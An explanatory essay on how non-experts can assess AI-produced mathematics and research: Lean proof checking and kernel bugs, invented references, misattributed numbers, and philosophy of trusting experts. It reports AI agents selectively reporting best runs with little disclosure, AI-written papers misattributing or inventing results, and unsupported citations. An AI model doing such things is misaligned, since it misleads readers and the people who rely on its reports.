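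Answering this question takes someone who knows both the mathematics and some Lean, and it can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense, because the theorem would be false if its list left out a real group. The proof would be weaker protection against a definition that was too broad.

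Learning enough Lean to check a formal statement may not take long. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor writes that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that his own papers had the right formal statements. But he already knew what those papers were supposed to say. An outsider who took the same classes might read the symbols without realising that a theorem should exclude zero.

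Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This check catches broken proofs, and someone who knows no mathematics can run it on a large enough computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He also recommends running AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because the code could in theory delete files.

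Code can compile without proving the theorem as stated, which is the subject of Buzzard's third question. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that an author can put in place of a missing proof. Authors can also add axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof, or redefine a familiar term. To catch such problems, someone writes the intended statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator checks whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement. Anyone with some technical skill can run comparator, but a mathematician should write or check the separate file. Lean's reference manual recommends comparator for any proof that might have been written to mislead, including all AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

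Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. A reader can guard against this by checking the proof with other kernels too, which takes computing time but no knowledge of mathematics.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows that mistakes can remain in the English description of a proof after automated checks. The AI-written website applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, although two files first needed repairs to compile under the newest version of Lean. But AI agents that compared the pages with the code found and corrected thirteen claims that went beyond what the files proved. All thirteen were in the English text, which kernels do not check, and the agents may have missed others. These were small files on one unusual site, so the results are weak evidence about mathematics in general.

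### How much of the October release had code

Buzzard puts the share of OpenAI's October manuscripts with Lean code at 45 percent. Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate.

The two percentages measure different things. About 325 of the 722 papers (45 percent) have code that covers all or part of the argument, while about 156 of the 372 problems those papers address (42 percent) have a complete certificate. Buzzard was also writing a month after OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which promised more formalizations as the company obtained them.

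Neither figure is the share of papers whose main theorem a computer has checked. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but an outsider who saw a folder of Lean files next to a paper would probably assume that it did.

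When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A few days later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the papers differed from their Lean versions, sometimes significantly. By 12 November many papers still had not passed all four of Buzzard's tests. He had no reason to think any would fail; people just had not done the remaining work yet.

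### A false disproof that the kernel accepted

The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026, a kernel bug let through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. No one has found an exception.

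On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, written with AI assistance, that seemed to prove the conjecture false. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. An author could put a meaningless expression there and prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's usual front end would have caught the expression, but code can send definitions straight to the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

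More worryingly, the code had also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but that version had an unrelated bug, and the false proof relied on both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs about a week before the report of the Lean bug.

Lawrence Paulson, a pioneer of proof assistants, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura drew the opposite lesson, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each of two programs. De Moura's argument seems stronger for anyone who keeps the checkers up to date. The repaired version of nanoda should have rejected the Collatz code, which would have been the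 kind of case Paulson says he doesn't know of.

Extra checkers help less if they share a design. Another Lean kernel, lean4lean, derives from the official one and had the same bug. A similar problem arises when three AI reviewers all miss the same error.

A stronger remedy is a checker that comes with a proof of its reliability. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's method can therefore never accept a proof of a contradiction. The proof addresses both programming mistakes in the checker and worries that Lean's logic itself is flawed.

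Con-leche could still go wrong if the software that turns its code into a running program has a bug. So Breitner used AI to translate it into the language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. To make both programs go wrong, a bug would have to affect two very different sets of tools. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. This would matter only if the kernel had accepted a false proof about con-leche and con-leche were also faulty.

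Since October, users have been able to run all of these kernels on their own code with one command. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that AI models have become very good at finding kernel bugs, but that he has not yet seen one try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

### Checking the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is the most famous open question about prime numbers. It states that all zeros of a particular function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on a single line. The release contained about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper that a person could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

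Lean users checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof passed each of Buzzard's tests. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory and Lean had examined it, so Alpöge had not chosen the wording. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof data. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several kernels then accepted the raw proof, including Lean's own, con-leche, con-ron and others written in different programming languages. These kernels worked from the raw data, so malicious instructions in the original code could not interfere with them.

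Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted that version too.

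An outsider can therefore have strong grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis without understanding any of the proof. The result would be wrong only if the experts had overlooked a mistake in a short, well-known statement, or if several differently built kernels, two of which have proofs of their reliability, had all accepted a false proof. Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and con-leche, which might raise doubts about that check's independence, but people wrote some of the other kernels.

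Most readers will know about these checks only from other people's reports. This indirect evidence is still unusually good, because the code is public and anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks.

A proof in ordinary prose does not offer the same assurance. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. An outsider would have no good way to tell whether those problems were fatal.

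### Proofs that nobody understands

The computer check of the Riemann proof did not explain the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how far people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. A result about idealised fluids, which had a readable proof as well as Lean code, came first. Rubinstein has started a guide to the Riemann proof with help from several AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

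Tao had warned about such cases a few months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He argues that mathematicians should treat a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even when a computer has verified it. A new result is most useful once other mathematicians have absorbed its ideas, connected them with what they already know and put them in textbooks. Tao also points out that human authors tend to write more carefully, or even apologetically, where they found an argument hard, which shows readers where to slow down. In AI-written proofs, the hard steps can read as smoothly as the routine ones.

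Whether this matters to outsiders depends on what they need. A programmer only needs to know that the theorem is correct to rely on a test for prime numbers that was previously guaranteed to work only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Someone who wants to adapt the argument to a slightly different problem needs to understand it, which is hard to do from 17 million lines of code.

A checked proof may still be unimportant, because the kernel accepts proofs of a deep theorem and of 2 + 2 = 4 alike. Avigad and colleagues think that Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. A check also doesn't show whose ideas the proof uses, and the committee that accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof complained about this.

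Most technical writing has no statement that Lean could check. In the example about concrete, an AI system could formalize the paper's mathematics perfectly, and a proof assistant could then confirm that the reported measurements imply a 30 percent reduction in rust. The proof assistant could not confirm that the humidity sensor worked, that anyone took the measurements or that twelve bars in one winter are enough to draw conclusions about bridges.

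For computer code, the usual substitute for a proof is a set of tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are much weaker than a proof because they cover only the cases that someone wrote down. The false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, for example, would pass a test for every n from 1 to 39. A proof covers every input, but only for the property it states. A proof that a program always sorts a list of patients by age would not reveal that the doctor wanted them sorted by urgency.

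## Tracing citations and numbers to their sources

Most technical papers depend on sources and measurements that a proof assistant cannot check, but readers can often check some of these. They can pick a claim, find the source cited for it, and see whether the source supports it. Few people do this unprompted. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, only one of the ten experts did.

Suppose the paper on rust in concrete claims that road salt shortens a bridge's life by ten years, and cites a 2019 article. The article may not exist. It may exist but say something else, perhaps that road salt shortens the life of a guard rail by ten years. Or it may support the claim. These three cases look about the same on the page, as Meiklejohn points out in *Science at LLM Speed* (2026), so the reader has to look the article up.

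Checking whether an article exists usually takes no training, and anyone who reads it can see that it is about guard rails. Other mismatches are harder to spot. If the article is about bridges that road crews salt every day, only someone who knows about bridges can say whether the result applies to a bridge salted twice a year. Confirming that a source supports a claim takes the most expertise, because the reader has to rule out every such mismatch.

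*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, includes similar rules for its AI checker. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support, and one the checker could not obtain does not count as a contradiction. The checker also judges separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. If a different article confirms the ten years, the claim about bridges is true but its citation is wrong.

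### References to papers that do not exist

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, knew that chatbots invent references. When he used one to polish a commentary, he checked every citation, but a journal editor questioned one and it turned out to be fake. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) reports that this led Topaz to audit about 2.5 million biomedical papers. His team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026). The share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026.

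In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references are invented, without identifying which ones. They measured the share of 111 million references that they could not match to any known work, then subtracted the share that had been unmatchable before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the estimate ranged from 0.2 percent of references on bioRxiv to 1.9 percent on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

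Most of the papers with invented references had only a few, so a reader who skims the bibliography can easily miss them. Journals often miss them too. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references were later published in journals, 85 percent of those references remained.

A failed search does not prove that a reference is fake. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier audit of 50 survey papers about language models. The January version reported that 17 percent of their references could not be traced. In November İlter reduced the figure to 0.14 percent, or 13 of 9,012 references. The original program had misread PDF files, for example by joining a reference's identifier to the words after it. None of the 939 references it had labelled "phantoms" was among the 13 fakes. Nine of the fakes were in papers from which the program had extracted no references.

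Nine of the 13 also mixed real and invented details. One had the correct identifier for the real paper Self-Refine, but it listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who followed the identifier would reach a real paper and might stop checking. Comparing the title and authors would take a few more seconds and reveal that the citation was fake.

### How ICLR 2026 screened its submissions

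The machine-learning conference ICLR, which had to check references on a large scale, announced in November 2025 that invented references broke its code of ethics (ICLR, 2025). It planned to use AI-text detectors to select papers for closer inspection, but to reject a paper only if a person found concrete evidence of a violation.

*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes how the conference checked submissions for fake references. An automated system extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, went through the flagged references first, and the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, then checked all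 of them again by hand. At least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed fake and let the authors appeal.

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and rejected 779 of them for violations of all kinds rather than on the basis of reviews. The organisers gave no separate count for invented references, but said these partly explain why the total was higher than in past years. GPTZero reported finding invented references in 50 of the 300 submissions it had scanned, but it sells AI-detection tools and so benefits commercially from a high count.

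The organisers concluded that invented references were widespread and relatively easy to detect. Detecting them still took a lot of human work. Other searches have also had problems with false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented.

Peer review did not reliably catch such references at another conference, ACL 2026, which covers language technology. ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted after finding that they cited non-existent work. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers among those published at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025.

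An invented reference shows that a paper's authors failed to check at least one source, though it does not show that the main result is wrong. It may also be a sign of other problems. Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025, manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, although the moderators do not systematically check reference lists.

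### Working links and unsupported claims

AI research reports usually cite web pages. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten AI systems and found that 5 to 18 percent did not open, depending on the system. They then looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They found no copy for 3 to 13 percent of all the addresses, so these had probably never existed. A reader can check any dead link the same way, although the archive is incomplete.

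Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of their links that were confirmed dead fell below 1 percent. But a working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cited but Not Verified* with reports by 14 models. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the report. The table shows the results for five of the models.

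| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has learned little about whether the page supports the claim. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

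The last column of the table probably makes the reports look worse than they were. The AI judge that scored them gave no credit when the cited page didn't address a claim or the answer was uncertain, so an unsupported claim was not necessarily false. The judge also treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that such percentages depend on the automated checker as well as the reports. Newer models may also do better.

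### A real number from the wrong experiment

The same kind of check works on a paper's own results, if its authors share their files. Suppose the concrete researchers publish a file with these entries:

| Entry in the results file | Average rust per bar |
|---|---|
| No salt | 30.6 mg |
| Salt, 2 percent dose | 26.0 mg |
| Salt, 4 percent dose | 21.4 mg |

The paper reports that a 2 percent dose reduced the average rust from 30.6 to 21.4 milligrams, or by 30 percent. But 21.4 is the result for the 4 percent dose, and the 2 percent dose reduced rust by only 15 percent. This is misattribution, which means citing a real number or source as support for something it does not support. A reader who only searches the file for 21.4 and checks the arithmetic will miss the error, because the number is there and the arithmetic is right. The reader can catch it without knowing any chemistry, but only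 by reading the label next to the number.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked for such errors in the 135 AI-written papers from *Into the Unknown*. They re-analyzed all 540 of the AI judge's judgments, four per paper, and confirmed that the failures were mainly mismatches between the text and the underlying work. In a typical case, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

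The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from a sample of 18 papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 matched the right record, 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and six had no source that the researchers could find. Some papers gave a standard deviation as an average, or credited a new method with the score of the method it was meant to beat. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81 percent of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

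Searching the files for a reported number is a poor way to check whether it is supported. This method accepted 87 percent of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95 percent in the other, because the files contain so many values that almost any number matches something. When the researchers slightly changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88 percent of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files.

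That last figure makes the estimate of four in five less certain, because a number an agent made up would usually appear in its files by coincidence. One of the misattributed numbers, a multiplier of 1.57 in a paper on quantum computing, matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Others are harder to explain as coincidence, such as a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the comparison method. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but some of the 47 numbers may be invented. The six without a source are not necessarily invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

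### Checking the label automatically

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks labels as well as numbers, without using a language model. It searches the result files for values that round to the number in the paper. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each value in the files:

score = shared words ÷ √(words around the number × words in either place)

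In the denominator, "words in either place" counts each different word once. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, above the pass mark of 0.12. Another paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11.

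A wrong number can also score well by chance if the files contain many similar results. The program therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are copies of the number with slightly different final digits. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

The program certified 85 of the 211 hand-labelled results, and 78 of those 85 (92 percent) were traceable. The researchers deliberately included many certified numbers in the sample, and they estimate that the program can certify about 23 percent of the results in the papers as a whole.

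The program did not certify the other 77 percent, but people could trace an estimated 57 percent of these numbers in one part of the sample and 72 percent in the other. A reader who treated every uncertified number as false would therefore usually be wrong. The program often missed a correct match because the sentence reported several numbers, so fewer of its words matched any single label.

Certification can also be wrong. The program might accept the 21.4 milligrams in the concrete example, because the labels for the two doses are almost identical. A person reading the file would be more likely to notice the difference.

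Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The program accepted only seven of the unsupported numbers. The two worked best together. Among the numbers the researchers had not used to tune any of the methods, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

The researchers ran the program on 99 of the papers. On average it certified 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8 and 17 percent in those of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of those seven, at 14 percent, although the AI judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge had only two or three conditions about numbers for each paper, so it may have checked the headline results and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat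 this explanation as a hypothesis that needs more hand-labelling.

### A second judge

The verdict on a whole paper also depends on which AI system grades it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers that GPT-6 Astra had judged, under the same instructions and conditions. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two systems agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

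Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's agents and then agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude was especially lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers this could be chance. The judges also ran in different software, and Claude graded most of the papers only once. No human experts settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The finding that 114 of the 135 papers failed on integrity therefore depends partly on the choice of judge.

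### What a matching record leaves open

A number can match its record and still be wrong, for example if a faulty sensor produced the record. Likewise, a citation can lead to a real article that supports the claim but is mistaken.

Tracing also does little to detect selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another evaluation, *InnovationEval*, in which AI agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents barely mentioned this selection, if at all. Each result came from a real run, so a reader could have traced it to the right log. But little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that the rules didn't allow.

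The method also needs files that most readers never see. *Into the Unknown* released each agent's code, logs and results, but some of the collections were too large for the program to process. A typical paper comes with much less, and many AI research reports come with only links. Someone who commissions a report from a research agent can ask for the files in advance. They can also ask the agent to save each result under a descriptive label and insert it into the text automatically. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this would prevent most of the misattribution they found. A reader who has only the finished PDF can look up its citations but cannot trace its new results to the work that produced them.

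## Judging the source instead of the text

Someone who has only the finished PDF can still ask who or what produced it. Hardwig thought relying on experts was often the only rational option, but he gave laypeople little help in choosing between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman tried to provide that help in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, has no opinions on the subject worth relying on, and cannot become an expert before having to decide.

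Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: how the two experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them (including any degrees they hold), what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Some of this evidence is harder to use with an AI-written paper, because Goldman was writing about people, and the source of such a paper is usually a combination of a model, the company that trained it and the person who posted the result.

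### How the source argues

According to Goldman, an argument can convince a novice in two ways. The novice may see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, but this seldom works in a technical dispute, because only specialists can tell whether most of the premises are true. The novice may also notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman considers this a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. Quick and smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too.

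The speed and fluency of a language model's answer are no evidence that it is right, because a model answers quickly and fluently either way. Having a reply to every objection is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a model can write a plausible reply to almost anything. Bad replies are still informative. If a model retracts a claim at the first objection, then reasserts it when the user objects to the retraction, an outsider can see that neither answer deserves much weight.

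### Credentials and interests

Goldman counts credentials as a kind of agreement, because examiners award degrees to candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. AI models have test scores instead. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many things the exam did not test, such as notice that a patient looks worse than yesterday, because medical schools teach those skills too. A model with the same score may not have them.

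Goldman also separates a field's primary questions, such as what causes a disease, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers think of it. Someone who can answer only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. Some research agents seem to fit this description. The one in Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, was better at surveying earlier research than at doing its own.

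A source's interests are often what an outsider can find out most easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company's account of its own model's achievements calls for similar caution, and the person who posts a paper may need a publication. Knowing about interests mostly gives a reader reasons to trust a source less, because a source with no stake in a question may still not be competent to answer it.

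A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too. Chat assistants may share such a bias. If developers train all of them on human approval, they may all lean towards answers that people like, and comparing two assistants won't reveal the bias.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use them, even though judging an expert's past answers seems to take the same expertise as judging the current one, because a question can be too hard for laypeople at one time and easy at another. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Likewise, a driver who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car runs again after the repair.

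How likely a few successes are to be luck depends on how many possible answers each question has. Someone guessing on ten yes-or-no questions will get them all right about one time in a thousand, and picking the one effective drug out of 10,000 by chance is ten times less likely. A source that repeatedly picks the right answer from many possible ones must have some way of knowing it, even if the novice has no idea what that is.

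Track records keep more of their value than the other four kinds of evidence when the source is an AI. People can test a popular model far more thoroughly than a human expert, because it answers more questions in a day than the expert does in a career. But a track record applies to a particular version of a model with particular tools, and may not carry over to the next version. It also has to include failures. OpenAI's October release, for example, covered fewer than a tenth of the problems the company had given its model. A reader deciding whether to believe a new paper needs to know how often the system's confident claims turned out to be right, including the unpublished ones.

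Many technical claims also never become easy to judge. Goldman's juror, who has to decide between two expert witnesses, can't leave the courtroom to investigate their past. A planner who reads about the rust-reducing salt can, but may find that no one has yet tested the research agent's earlier advice on a bridge.

### When another voice adds nothing

When a source has no track record, a reader may look for other people who agree with it. Goldman warns against simply counting them. His examples are a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that someone hears from four people who all got it from the same place.

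The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with counting. Suppose a reader considers the claim about the salt as likely to be true as false. An engineer would endorse it 80 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false, so the engineer's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the reader's confidence from 50 to 80 percent. When a colleague agrees with the engineer, the reader should multiply the odds again by

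chance that the colleague agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the colleague agrees if the claim is false

A colleague who always agrees with the engineer contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the reader's confidence unchanged. So does one who agrees 40 percent of the time whether the engineer is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A colleague who agrees 90 percent of the time when the engineer is right and 45 percent when the engineer is wrong contributes a factor of 2, which raises the reader's confidence to about 89 percent. To contribute that much, the colleague needs some independent way to tell whether the engineer is right, such as another experiment or a critical look at the engineer's reasons.

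A small group that reached its view independently can outweigh a much larger group of followers. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists just because they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind this argument and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. He objects that followers may have chosen well whom to follow. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, describes his example of people who trust a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. These people may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. Andrew Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate science. He argues that even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that humans are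 warming the planet, their agreement would still be evidence, because they can tell which colleagues are competent.

In a made-up example, a forecaster predicts rain on a day when rain is as likely as not. The listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90 percent of the time, or to be guessing, and right 50 percent of the time. The prediction therefore raises the listener's estimate of the chance of rain to 70 percent. The listener then learns that a neighbour follows this forecaster. The neighbour would follow 90 percent of good forecasters but only 10 percent of guessers, so the forecaster is now 90 percent likely to be good. This raises the chance of rain to 86 percent, although the neighbour knows nothing about the weather.

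Goldman's formula gives the same result if the listener includes the doubt about the forecaster. The neighbour is more likely to follow good forecasters, who make more correct predictions, and so is more likely to agree with a true prediction than a false one. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often followers choose their leader blindly. Goldman's guru has followers who would believe him whatever his record, while Coady has in mind people who looked at the record first.

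In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett proposes counting several people's opinions as one if anyone who knew one of them could have predicted the rest with certainty. In his example, one person judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of others judge it by the way the chicken walks. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the two methods disagree about a chicken, an onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, even though millions of people give one of them.

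A thousand people who got the same answer from the same chatbot provide little more evidence than one of them, because they all consulted copies of one model. A model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, so asking the same question several times can show that an answer is unstable. If two companies' models share blind spots, asking the second adds less evidence than asking an independent expert.

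Coady's point applies to the people who choose a model. Programmers have seen whether a model's code runs, so their preference for that model is some evidence that it writes good code. The model's popularity for questions about monetary policy is weaker evidence that its answers are right, because few of the people asking could tell.

### How much laypeople can find out

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that citizens don't have to judge complex science themselves if they can reliably tell what trustworthy scientists agree on. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily do this, and uses global warming as her example.

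Her method starts by ranking people's expertise, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers whose results their colleagues use and the leaders of the field. The layperson then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest, plagiarism or made-up data, and for signs of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or refusing to share data without a good reason. Ignoring objections is another bad sign. For example, someone might claim that no fossils show one species turning into another, then simply repeat the claim after hearing a list of fossils that lead from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. A layperson can tell without knowing any biology that this doesn't answer the objection.

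Finally, the layperson checks for a consensus by looking at surveys of scientists, reviews of the literature and statements by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. Anderson advises accepting a consensus even if a few scientists dissent, and suspending judgment if none has formed yet.

Global warming is an easy case, because thousands of scientists have studied it for decades and several organisations have published summaries for the public. Finding the consensus on a narrower question can mean choosing between review articles and judging whether a survey asked the right people, skills that most schools don't teach. People who already hold a mistaken opinion may also misapply the criteria, for example by assuming that the scientists who agree with them are the honest ones.

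A new AI-written paper is even harder to judge this way. Anderson's ranking can place the person who posted it but not the model. Some of her warning signs still apply well, since a reader can see that a company has withheld its logs or announced a result to the press before specialists could look at it. But there is rarely a consensus on a week-old paper, and without one she advises suspending judgment. The reader can still check whether the paper contradicts an existing consensus and whether it acknowledges doing so.

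These methods are hard to apply in some fields. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can recognise other experts in it. Such a field has no test of expertise that outsiders can understand and no links to a field that has one. Aeronautical engineering is not an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. Particle physics has no such test of its own, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see that their reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely islands, and suggests that philosophy and macroeconomics may be too. He calls a field a "cognitive swamp" if it has tests but outsiders find them very hard to use, as in high finance before the mortgage crash.

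A field can also become less isolated. Nguyen admits to being unable to tell a good number theory proof from "mechanically generated garbage". Proof assistants now provide a test whose result such a reader can understand, at least when someone has written the theorem in code and experts have checked its statement.

Even on an island, people with some expertise can find others who have more. Nguyen gives the example of an academic adviser who keeps producing arguments that the student had not considered and, on reflection, finds better than their own. But people with bad judgment tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes and then reinforce them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Chatbots could make it more common if users choose one whose moral or artistic advice already seems wise to them and it then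 adapts to what they like.

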